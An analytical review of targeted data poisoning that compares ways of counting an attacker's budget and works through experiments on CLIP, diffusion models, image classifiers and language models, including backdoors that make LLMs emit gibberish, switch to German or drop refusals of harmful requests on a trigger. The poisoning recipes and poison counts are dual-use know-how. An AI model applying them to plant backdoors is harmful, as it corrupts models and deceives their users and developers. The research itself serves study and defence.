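# Poisoning budget and dataset composition in targeted data poisoning

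## What targeted poisoning is and how its budget is counted

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to fail on chosen inputs but work normally on others, so that ordinary accuracy tests reveal little. The corrupted samples, or poisons, usually make up a tiny part of the training set. Researchers disagree about whether to count them as a share of the whole set, as an absolute number, or relative to the clean data on the targeted subject.

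In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) took CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and trained it further on some 32,000 photographs with five captions each. They mixed in 25 poisoned samples that paired captions about sheep with photographs of aeroplanes. When they then searched for images using new captions about sheep, an aeroplane appeared among the first ten results in 94% of searches, against 20% with a clean model. Ordinary searches were almost unaffected, with the right photograph appearing in the first ten results 96.8% of the time, down from 97.1%. Here sheep are the attacked concept, whose learned meaning the poison must override, and aeroplanes are the destination concept, which the attacker wants the model to produce instead.

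### One image, a trigger, or a whole concept

The sheep attack redirects a whole concept, but an attacker can have the smaller goal of making the model misclassify one particular image. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, added a random photograph to the training data under captions that suited a randomly chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded 40% of the time with three such samples among 3 million. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, have since reported success rates of up to 95.83% on the same goal, using captions whose background details fit the wrong class better.

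A backdoor affects many inputs, but only those that contain a trigger, which is a pattern or phrase the attacker chooses. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch that covered less than 1% of the image. With 300 poisons in 3 million samples, about half of their attempts to have patched images classified as the chosen class succeeded. In language models, the trigger is a phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models that write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) point out in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that a backdoor attacker must modify both the training data and the input.

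An attack that overrides a concept needs no trigger. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) made text-to-image models draw a cat whenever a prompt contained the word "dog", so users would encounter the fault through ordinary requests. Such poisons have to compete with all the clean pictures of dogs in the training data, whereas an invented trigger may not occur in any clean sample.

Papers differ on whether to group backdoors with attacks on single test images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use "targeted poisoning" only for attacks on single test images. They exclude backdoors because the difficulty of a backdoor depends largely on its trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues class both as targeted misclassification.

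### How the models learn, and from whom

CLIP is a contrastive image-text model with two neural networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a shared space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For each batch, training adjusts both networks to move the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of the billion or so mismatched pairings further apart, where closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. To classify a photograph, the user writes one caption per candidate class ("a photo of a cat") and picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. Training does not check whether captions are true, so if a photograph of an aeroplane is captioned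 as a sheep, training moves their embeddings closer together each time the pair appears in a batch.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Each training step adds a random amount of noise to a captioned image, and a network predicts that noise from the noisy image and the caption. Training minimises the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, averaged over the dataset. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the network works on a compressed version of the image, and cross-attention layers let the words of the caption influence different regions of it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. If enough training images captioned "dog" show cats, the network learns to produce cats for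 that word.

Both kinds of model need far more captioned images than people could label by hand, so developers gather them from the web. CLIP's training set held 400 million image-caption pairs. LAION-5B, a public dataset, has about five billion entries, which contain image addresses and captions rather than the images themselves (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*). Software takes the captions from the surrounding web pages. Whoever trains a model downloads the images later, from sites they don't control and that may have changed since the dataset was compiled. People can also post captioned images and wait for a scraper to collect them. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Shan and colleagues later released their method as a program that artists can use to deter unauthorised scraping, and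 counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days.

### Three measures and how they are linked

Let *p* be the number of poisoned samples in the training set, *N* the total number of training samples, and *m* the number of clean samples about the attacked concept. There are then three ways to state an attacker's budget:

- the poison count, *p*;
- the whole-set share, *p/N*, which most papers call the poisoning rate;
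- the class share, *p/m*, which can exceed 100%, since nothing stops the poisons from outnumbering the clean samples.

The budget is usually counted as the poisoned share of the whole training set. Xu and colleagues define it this way and use 1% by default. Recent work on vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, does the same. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) compares rates of 1% and about 5%, and *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports its results by poison rate. Souly and colleagues instead fix the number of poisoned samples, and Shan and colleagues compare the number of poisoned samples with the amount of clean data on the targeted concept.

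A single quantity connects the two shares. Write *f* = *m/N* for the concept's frequency, the fraction of the training set that concerns it. Then

*p/N* = (*m/N*) × (*p/m*) = *f* × (*p/m*).

In data collected from the web, *f* is very small. Shan and colleagues studied LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, and found the word "dog" in about 0.1% of the captions. More than 92% of concepts each appeared in fewer than 0.04%. They call this concept sparsity. For a concept as common as "dog", poisons that make up 0.001% of the whole set make up 1% of the class. In curated test sets, *f* is much larger. One benchmark from Schwarzschild and colleagues has 2,500 images in ten equal classes, so *f* is 10%, and its 25 poisons are 1% of the whole set and 10% of a class.

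If the dataset grows with its proportions unchanged, *f* stays the same and both shares change by the same factor, whatever *p* is, so no outcome can support one share over the other. The ratio between the two shares differs only if *f* does, either because the dataset's composition has changed or because a common concept is being compared with a rare one.

Take 100 poisons in 1 million samples, of which 2,000 concern the attacked concept. The dataset then grows tenfold in one of two ways.

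| Dataset | *N* | *m* | *f* | *p* | *p/N* | *p/m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 2,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 0.01% | 5% |
| Larger, *f* fixed | 10 million | 20,000 | 0.2% | 100 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| Larger, *m* fixed | 10 million | 2,000 | 0.02% | 100 | 0.001% | 5% |

If attack success depends on the whole-set share, the attacker needs 1,000 poisons in either of the larger datasets to do as well as before. If it depends on the count, 100 are enough in both. If it depends on the class share, the attacker needs 1,000 when *f* is fixed but only 100 when *m* is fixed. Growing the dataset with *f* fixed therefore doesn't show which of the two shares matters, and growing it with *m* fixed doesn't show whether the class share or the count matters.

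Both kinds of growth have counterparts in real datasets. Yang and colleagues made smaller versions of COCO, a set of captioned photographs, by taking half or a quarter of every class, which leaves *f* unchanged. Radford and colleagues built CLIP's training set from 500,000 search queries and accepted at most 20,000 pairs for each. Once a query reaches that limit, it gains no more pairs, but the rest of the set can keep growing.

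*m* is the hardest of the three quantities to define. The word "sculpture" occurs in 0.032% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions, but when Shan and colleagues also counted samples for related concepts, the figure rose to 0.98%, about thirty times as much. Using the broader count would reduce any class share by the same factor. A backdoor meant to work on every input attacks no single concept, so *m* has no obvious value.

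The poisoning budget also depends on the unit counted. The 25 poisoned samples in the sheep attack make 125 image-caption pairs, so *p* is 25 or 125, although the share of the whole set is 0.08% either way. With text, even the share can depend on the unit. Souly and colleagues express 250 documents as 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model reads) of their largest model, but the share of training documents may differ.

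The sheep attack also shows how much the measures can differ. Its training data included only 25 photographs labelled "sheep", equal to the number of poisons. Based on those labels, the whole-set share was 0.08% and the class share was 100%, though the true class share is lower if the unlabelled photographs, which made up most of the set, also contained sheep.

### What "target class" can mean

Papers on poisoning use "target class" in two opposite senses. Schwarzschild and colleagues use it for the class of the image under attack (the attacked concept). Yang and colleagues use it for the destination class, so in their attack from sheep to aeroplanes, sheep are the "original class" and aeroplanes the "target class". Yao and colleagues also use it for the destination, but call the other side the "source class". Carlini and Terzis call the image under attack the "target image" and the label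 the attacker wants it to receive the "target label".

A claim that clean data in the target class makes an attack harder may therefore refer to clean images of sheep or of aeroplanes. The difference is hard to see in balanced test sets, because 25 poisons are the same proportion of any class of 250. It is easier to see in web data, where some concepts are much more common than others. In LAION-Aesthetic, for example, "portrait" is about twenty times as frequent as "alien".

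The phrase "poisons within the target class" is also ambiguous because it can mean a number or a share. In the table's first row, it could mean 100 or 5%. When the dataset grows at a fixed *f*, the number stays at 100 but the share drops to 0.5%, so two people who use the same phrase may expect opposite results. The poisons also aren't always in the attacked class. In clean-label attacks, where every poison keeps a label that looks correct, they often have the destination class's label.

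### Measures of success

The attack success rate is the proportion of trials or test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Papers differ in what they count as a trial. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and measured the fraction that put the chosen image in the chosen class, so each model accounts for about three percentage points. Xu and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the model predicts the chosen class, and they repeat each attack eight times when training from scratch.

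Shan and colleagues generated 1,000 images with each poisoned model and counted those that a CLIP classifier did not recognise as the attacked concept. This test is easier to pass because, in an attack on "dog", a ruined picture of a dog counts as much as a clean picture of a cat. Even their unpoisoned models scored up to 8%. For backdoors, Souly and colleagues also report two figures, one for whether the model still behaves normally without the trigger and one for whether it does so with a phrase that resembles the trigger.

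In search tasks, an attack's success is measured by how results are ranked. Hit@K is the fraction of queries for which a destination image appears among the first K results. The 94% in the sheep example is a Hit@10. MinRank is the position of the highest-ranked destination image, averaged over queries, so a lower value means a stronger attack. In the sheep attack, it fell from 51 to 2.2.

MinRank and Hit@10 both depend on how many images the search covers. On COCO, Yang and colleagues redirected captions about boats to pictures of dogs and got a MinRank of 15 and a Hit@10 of only 52%. In both this test and the sheep test, the best-placed destination image ranked, on average, in the top 0.5%. The COCO scores look much weaker, but that test used 3,900 images and the sheep test used 500.

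Carlini and Terzis introduced the backdoor z-score to save computing time, because measuring a backdoor's success rate required training 32 models for every setting. To compute the score, they take the average similarity between the embeddings of two images that both carry the trigger, subtract the average for two ordinary images, and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the ordinary similarities. Their printed formula divides by the variance instead, but they describe the results in standard deviations, and only that reading fits their numbers. Triggered pairs had a similarity of 0.78 and ordinary pairs about 0.1, a gap they describe as five standard deviations. Dividing by the variance would give a score near 37.

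The z-score is steadier than a success rate, and eight models per setting were enough. But it measures how tightly the triggered images cluster, and they could in principle cluster tightly around the wrong class.

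## The view that the share of the whole training set decides

The case for the whole-set share starts from what training minimises. A model with parameters *θ* has a loss on each sample, a number that measures how badly the model fits it. Training looks for the *θ* with the lowest average loss over all *N* samples. Each sample has a weight of 1/*N* in that average, so *p* poisons together have a weight of *p/N*. Writing *ε* for this share,

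average loss = (1 − *ε*) × (average loss on clean samples) + *ε* × (average loss on poisons).

The poison count and the size of the dataset enter the formula only through *ε*. Replacing every sample, clean or poisoned, with ten copies of itself would give ten times as many poisons but leave the average loss unchanged for every *θ*, so the best *θ* would also stay the same. Copying only the clean samples would reduce *ε* to about a tenth of its value, and the poisons would then have less effect on which *θ* is best, as the dilution argument holds.

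Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, make the argument precise. Training settles where the average gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is zero. An attacker who wants the model to end up at a particular *θ* therefore needs poisons whose gradients there cancel those of the clean data:

(1 − *ε*) × (average clean gradient) + *ε* × (average poison gradient) = 0.

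The average poison gradient must point the opposite way from the clean one and be (1 − *ε*)/*ε* times as large, which is 99 times at a share of 1% and 999 times at 0.1%. Whether poisons can produce a gradient that large depends on the loss. In least-squares regression, a single sample's gradient can be as large as the attacker likes, so any share above zero is enough. In logistic regression, a standard method for sorting inputs into two classes, a sample's gradient is bounded in the direction that matters, so for many choices of *θ* no set of poisons can succeed below a threshold share. This threshold doesn't depend on *N*.

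A second theoretical argument concerns single test inputs. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes that if the best possible learner needs *n* clean samples to classify an input correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about *N/n* poisons in a training set of *N*. The maximum tolerable share would then be about 1/*n* at any dataset size. The intuition is that once 1/*n* of the data is poisoned, *n* random samples contain one poison on average.

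Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for several simple problems. One problem has *k* equally common classes, *n* is proportional to *k*, and poisoning about 1/*k* of the set defeats any learner. But each class also makes up 1/*k* of the set, so the result is equally consistent with the view that the share of the class decides. The conjecture assumes an attacker who can delete samples as well as add them. It also concerns the best possible defence, so ordinary training may fail with far fewer poisons.

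The weak point of the dilution argument is its assumption that clean and poisoned samples compete. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) points out that large neural networks can fit almost any training data. If an attacker could add the chosen image with a wrong label, the network could fit that sample along with all the others. Where no clean sample contradicts the poisons, their small weight may slow the learning of the poisoned behaviour without preventing it. This may explain the later finding by Souly and colleagues that backdoors in language models depend on the number of poisons and hardly at all on their share.

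### Percentages as the standard budget

Some of the early percentages come from attacks on overall accuracy. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, raised a classifier's error on film reviews from 12% to 23% by adding 3% poisoned data. According to *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024), such attacks often need to poison a large proportion of the data, while targeted attacks and backdoors generally need less.

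A budget of 1% became common for targeted attacks on image classifiers. Geiping and colleagues describe the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training set, "usually less than 1%". They made a network misclassify the chosen image in 90% of trials by poisoning 1% of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images in ten classes. On ImageNet, which has over a million images, poisoning 0.05% achieved this in 80% of trials. The shares differ by a factor of twenty, but the counts are close, at 500 images for CIFAR-10 and somewhat more than 500 for ImageNet. The datasets and the permitted changes to each image also differed, so this is only a hint that the share might be the wrong measure.

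Backdoor research used similar figures. *Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) states that an attacker who can change labels usually needs to poison less than 1% of the training set for almost complete success. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) instead states budgets as a share of the destination class. Its attack succeeded more than half the time on half of CIFAR-10's classes with 75 poisoned images, which is 1.5% of a class but 0.15% of the whole training set.

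These percentages made web-scale attacks look impractical. Carlini and Terzis reported that earlier clean-label attacks needed to poison 1% of the training set on average, and that attacks on semi-supervised learning, in which most training images have no label, needed 0.1%. They wrote that at the rates of earlier attacks on classifiers, an attacker would have to modify a million images in CLIP's training set, which they called unrealistic. Their own attack succeeded with three samples in 3 million, which showed that the earlier percentages did not apply to their attack.

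Researchers still report poisoning rates. In *STONE* (2025), a backdoor attack on models that classify 3D shapes succeeded more than half the time at a rate of 0.3%, even in the hardest settings, and raising the rate above 2% helped little. In *CIS-BA* (2025), a backdoor in an object detector reached its full effect at about 0.9%. However, a mathematical analysis in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that a higher rate can strengthen a model's response to a weak trigger but weaken its response to a strong one. In a dataset of fixed size, raising the rate also raises the number of poisoned examples by the same factor, so such results can't show which of the two matters.

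### COCO at three sizes

A better test changes the size of the dataset and keeps the poisoning rate fixed. Yang and colleagues did this with their attack from boats to dogs. Their full COCO training set has about 118,000 photographs in 78 classes, with five captions per photograph. They compared it with half-size (medium) and quarter-size (small) versions. They poisoned 0.24% of each set, fine-tuned the same pre-trained CLIP model on it, and tested all three resulting models on the same images. They report that attack performance was "not correlated with the data size".

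The full set contained 284 poisoned photographs. At the same poisoning rate, the medium set must have had about 142 and the small set about 71. If the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned photographs, it should have been weakest on the small set. The observed result is expected if success depends on the poisoned share of the whole training set, but also if it depends on the poisoned share of the class, because the sampling kept both shares fixed.

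The result is compatible with the count view only if the attack was already saturated, meaning that 71 poisons achieved as much as 284 could. Results from the same paper's sheep attack, which was also run at different poisoning rates, make this plausible. In that attack, 25 poisons lowered the MinRank from 51 to 2.2, but about 10 poisons, a rate of 0.03%, were enough to lower it to 6, which is most of the drop.

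The attacks also performed well after one or two of the planned ten passes through the data. CLIP trains on poisoned photographs a total of 568 times in two passes over the full COCO set, and 710 times in ten passes over the small set. If 568 exposures were enough, the small set's 71 poisons may have been enough too, although repeating a few photographs is not the same as showing many different ones.

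Other results are evidence against saturation. The attack's Hit@10 was 52% on the full set but 71% when Yang and colleagues kept one caption per photograph, so 52% was not the most this kind of attack could achieve. They also found that the attack on the full COCO set grew stronger as the poisoning rate rose, which rules out saturation unless all the improvement came below 0.06%, the rate at which the full set would contain 71 poisons. Running the attack on the full set with exactly 71 poisons would settle the question. It should succeed as often as on the small set if the number of poisons decides, and less often if their share does.

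### Overall damage follows the rate, up to a point

The poisoning rate more clearly affects how much a model deteriorates overall. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text. They mixed in exchanges in which the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was gibberish or French, and measured the poisoning rate in tokens. They compared each poisoned model's perplexity on clean text with that of a clean model of the same design, trained for the same time on the same number of tokens. Perplexity is higher the worse a model predicts the next token.

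The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed a power law:

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*.

Under this law, doubling the poisoning rate multiplies the damage by 2^*a*. A simple calculation gives *a* = 2, so doubling the rate would quadruple the damage. A small share of poison moves the best *θ* by a distance proportional to *ε*, and because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, it rises with the square of that distance. But the measured exponents were not whole numbers, and both *a* and *C* changed with model size and during training, so the rate alone doesn't determine even the overall damage.

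To explain the fractional exponents, Halder and colleagues analyse a simplified regression problem in which each sample carries information about just one of many parameters. If every parameter has plenty of clean samples, they dilute the poison, and its influence on each parameter is proportional to *ε*. If each parameter has only a few, a single poison can outweigh the clean samples for that parameter. The rate then determines how many parameters are affected, but not how badly. In this problem, only clean data on the same parameter dilutes a poison, however large the rest of the dataset is.

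Overall damage is different from the success of a targeted attack, which Halder and colleagues did not measure. Perplexity is an average over all clean text, and a targeted attack is designed to leave that average unchanged. When Yang and colleagues poisoned COCO, the share of ordinary captions that retrieved the right photograph in the first ten results rose from 83.6% to 86.6%.

The two outcomes can also need very different amounts of poison. Lu and colleagues cite an attack on overall accuracy that used 3% poison on CIFAR-10 and lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by 5.5 percentage points. Geiping and colleagues achieved their 90% success with 1% poison against the same type of network on the same dataset. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) offers a reason. To reduce overall accuracy, one set of poisons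 has to affect many test inputs at once, and the poisons that work for one input may do nothing for another. The power law is therefore evidence about general quality and can't be used to calculate how many poisons a chosen input or concept requires.

### The same 1% at different sizes

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the share view over a much wider range of training-set sizes than Yang and colleagues did. They always poisoned 1% of the training images, from 5 in 500 up to 500 in the full 50,000 of CIFAR-10. Two of their four attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, try to get one chosen image misclassified, and the other two, clean-label and hidden-trigger, are backdoors. If the share of the whole training set determined success, each attack's success rate would be the same at every size.

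| Poisons / training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 100 / 10,000 | 72% | 82% | 4% | 55% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 72% | 55% | 30% | 59% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 80% | 43% | 68% | 62% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

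The standard errors are mostly between four and seven percentage points, too small to explain the largest changes. As the dataset grew, feature collision became more successful and convex polytope much less so, and their success rates were equal at 200 poisons. With the same 1% budget, convex polytope therefore appears to be the stronger attack on 5,000 images but the weaker one on all 50,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the percentage is not a useful measure for comparing attacks. Convex polytope's decline is equally hard to reconcile with the view that only the number of poisons matters, since that number rose a hundredfold.

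Defenders of the share view could argue that dataset size also changes the model. The clean-label backdoor was the only one of the four attacks tested on networks trained from scratch, which perform poorly when the dataset is small. A ResNet-18 trained on 2,500 of the images reached 60% accuracy, compared with 95% on the full set. Better models may partly explain the backdoor's late rise. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with the same pre-trained network for all four attacks, the trends still differed. Between 5 and 500 poisons, the success rate of feature collision rose from 2% to 18% and that of convex polytope fell from 19% to 4%, while neither backdoor exceeded 10%.

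These results also make the COCO experiment less decisive, because it covered only a fourfold range of sizes. Between 50 and 200 poisons, no attack in the table changed by more than 13 points, and changes that small could be chance. Between 100 and 400, also a fourfold range, convex polytope fell from 82% to 43% and the clean-label backdoor rose from 4% to 68%.

The same paper nevertheless contains good evidence that clean data weakens an attack. In the repeated experiment, the dataset grew with the number of poisons. In another test with the same pre-trained network, Schwarzschild and colleagues added poisons but kept the dataset at 2,500 images. Comparing the two shows how well a fixed number of poisons works with more clean data.

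| Poisons | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

For every number of poisons, both attacks did worse in the larger dataset. Clean data therefore did dilute the poisons in these experiments, even though a 1% share did not have the same effect at every size. It is less clear which clean data diluted them. All the poisons in a trial came from a single class, which had only 250 images in the smaller dataset, so 250 poisons left that class with no clean images. In the set of 25,000, it would still have had about 2,250.

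## The view that the number of poisoned samples decides

The dilution argument compares average losses and leaves out how long training lasts. In a larger dataset each poison has less weight in the average, but a pass through the data also takes more steps, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose training makes one pass in batches of *B* samples. It then takes *N/B* steps, and each batch contains on average *B* × (*p/N*) poisons. Every poison has a weight of 1/*B* in its batch's average gradient, and the learning rate *η* sets how far the parameters move at each step. If *g* is the size of a typical poison's gradient and all the poisons push in the same direction, together they move the parameters by about

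(*N/B*) × (*B* × *p/N*) × (*η/B*) × *g* = *η* × *p* × *g* / *B*.

At a fixed learning rate and batch size, the size of the dataset doesn't change how far a given number of poisoned samples pushes the model. For example, 100 poisoned samples push it as far in a dataset of a billion samples as in one of a million.

Clean samples may push it back, however. Suppose each poison strengthens the unwanted association by an amount *a*, and each clean sample removes a small fraction *δ* of the strength *s* reached so far. With the poisons spread evenly, about *N/p* clean samples separate one from the next. There are two simple cases:

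- If *δN* is far below 1, clean data removes almost nothing over the whole of training, and the final strength is about *a* × *p*. Success then depends on the poison count.
- If *δN* is far above 1, but little is lost between one poison and the next, the association grows only until that loss, *s* × *δ* × *N/p*, equals the gain *a* from one poison. The final strength is then (*a/δ*) × (*p/N*), and success depends on the whole-set share.

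The count view amounts to claiming that *δ* is close to zero for data on unrelated subjects. This is most plausible for a backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean data. But even a small positive *δ* makes *δN* large in a large enough dataset, so an attack's success could depend on the number of poisoned samples in smaller datasets and on their share of the data in larger ones.

### CLIP on datasets of different sizes

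In 2021, Carlini and Terzis argued that contrastive models such as CLIP overfit their training samples more than ordinary classifiers do, so a few poisoned pairs that link a photograph to the wrong class might be enough for an attack to work, whatever else the dataset contains.

Carlini and Terzis tried their single-image attack on two datasets. On Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with three poisons. On a 15-million-pair subset of YFCC, a similar collection, it succeeded 20% of the time with 15 poisons. They concluded that the larger dataset "isn't much harder" to poison.

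These figures don't fit a constant count. If only the number of poisons mattered, 15 should have worked at least as often as three, but they worked half as often. Poisons made up one in a million samples of the whole set in both cases, so the share view predicts equal success. Each rate comes from 32 trials, with standard errors of about nine and seven percentage points, so the 20-point gap may be chance. Chance would have to explain a larger discrepancy under the count view, because that view predicts a gap in the other direction.

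The two datasets differ in content as well as size, but later results suggest that the difference in content matters little, because single images were about equally easy to attack in both when the datasets were the same size. In 2025, Yao and colleagues trained CLIP on a million pairs from each collection. With 35 poisoned captions per image, an earlier attack that used ordinary captions of the wrong class succeeded on 15 of 24 images with Conceptual Captions and 16 of 24 with YFCC.

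Carlini and Terzis varied dataset size more directly in a backdoor experiment. Training on more data would have cost too much, so they cut Conceptual Captions down to as few as 50,000 pairs and held the number of poisoned samples at 300 or 75. They measured the result with the backdoor z-score, which shows how tightly images containing the trigger cluster together.

| Poisons | Training pairs | Whole-set share | Backdoor |
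|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50,000 | 0.6% | strong |
| 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | strong |
| 75 | 1 million | 0.0075% | strong |
| 75 | 2 million | 0.0038% | weaker |
| 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | weaker |

With 300 poisons, the z-score stayed almost constant over a sixtyfold range of dataset sizes, which Carlini and Terzis found surprising. They suggest that above some threshold number of poisons, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. In the full dataset, the z-score was 2.5 with 75 poisons, compared with about 5 with 300.

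A threshold share explains the table just as well as a threshold count, although the experiment is often taken as evidence for the count. Every strong backdoor had a share of at least 0.0075% and every weaker one had less than 0.004%, so any threshold between those values separates them. No threshold count can separate them, because 75 poisons were enough in a million pairs but not in 3 million. The flat result for 300 poisons shows that extra share above the threshold adds nothing, but saturation would produce this under either view. A run with 300 poisons in a larger dataset, such as 10 million pairs, would have distinguished the two views.

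In the same paper, Carlini and Terzis also varied the size of the model while keeping the data fixed. They never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. Models with 5 million parameters sometimes reached a z-score of 5.4 and sometimes only 0.3, while those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9. Developers usually enlarge the model and the dataset together, so the greater susceptibility of larger models could hide some of the effect of diluting the poisoned samples.

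### Language models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters

The best evidence for the count view comes from 72 language models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch in 2025. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers normally used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing, so the largest models trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. To vary the amount of clean text without changing the model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the normal amount. They ran each combination three times.

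The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger. To test it, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages, let the model continue them, and recorded how much the perplexity of the continuations rose. They count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise ended above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

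The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens, but only 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had required a fixed share of the training tokens, an attack that worked with 250 documents on the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 on the largest.

The runs with half and double the data are even more informative because they hold model size constant. The shares below are calculated from the average document length.

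| Model | Poisoned documents | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 100 | 6 billion | 0.0028% | no |
| 600 million | 250 | 24 billion | 0.0018% | yes |
| 2 billion | 100 | 20 billion | 0.0008% | no |
| 2 billion | 250 | 80 billion | 0.0005% | yes |

For both models, the attack failed at the higher share and succeeded at the lower one, a comparison the CLIP experiment lacked. No threshold share can explain this pattern, but a threshold between 100 and 250 documents can.

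The timing of the effect is also consistent with this view. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked on the study, published curves of backdoor strength against the number of poisoned documents each model had trained on. In the 600-million-parameter model, the effect appeared after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the model trained on half the usual amount of data, the usual amount, or double. By that point, a model on double the data had trained on four times as much clean text as one on half the data, but the effect did not take obviously more poisoned documents to appear.

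The number of poisoned documents needed varied slightly with model size. The effect began after about 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models, earlier than in the smallest. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity rose late in training and by only about 240, compared with 400 or more in the others. With 500 documents, this difference disappeared, and perplexity had risen by about 355 to 460 in all four sizes by the end of training.

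Larger models therefore seem to learn the backdoor from fewer examples, as in the CLIP experiment. The result may stay constant between 600 million and 13 billion parameters because extra clean text weakens the attack slightly and extra parameters make up for it. Souly and colleagues allow for this. Their runs with half and double the data put a bound on how much extra clean text can weaken the attack, but only over a fourfold range of data.

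They also tested a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models at different rates reached similar success rates after training on the same number of poisoned samples, although those at low rates had trained on far more clean text by then. The number needed changed appreciably only when batches were very densely poisoned. The amount of clean text the model had trained on before the first poisoned sample made no difference. Versions of Pythia from a quarter of the way through training, halfway and almost the end all learned the behaviour from four fully poisoned batches.

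### Fine-tuning and the meaning of "near-constant"

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. Its datasets are small, so experiments can test a wider range of sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when they contained the trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and ran each setting five times. The attack's success rate depended on the number of poisoned samples and hardly changed with the amount of clean data, though the composition of these datasets limits what the results show about the class share.

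They found the same with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the switch to German. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. This evidence is weaker because they ran each setting only one to three times.

The title of the paper calls the number "near-constant" rather than constant. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues used a program that searches for simple equations to fit the success rates. For Llama it found, with *S* as the success rate,

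*S* = 0.86 × *N*^(−0.86^*p*).

As *p* grows, 0.86^*p* shrinks towards zero, and *S* rises towards 86% whatever the size of the dataset. Solving for the number of poisons gives

*p* = log[ log *N* / log(0.86/*S*) ] / log(1/0.86).

Dataset size still affects the number of poisons needed, but only through the logarithm of its logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. For a success rate of 50%, the equation gives about 17 poisons in 1,000 samples and 20 in 100,000. Under the share view, the larger dataset would need 1,700. Squaring the dataset size, for example from 1,000 samples to a million, doubles log *N* and adds fewer than five poisons.

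The equation for GPT-3.5 has a similar form:

*S* = (2/*N*)^(0.9^*p*).

For 80% success, the formula implies that about 17% more poisoned samples are needed when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. Its constants are too coarse to predict actual numbers, since it gives 32 to 37 poisoned samples where the experiments needed 50 to 90. Rounding could explain the mismatch, because replacing 0.9 with 0.94 in the formula nearly doubles the prediction.

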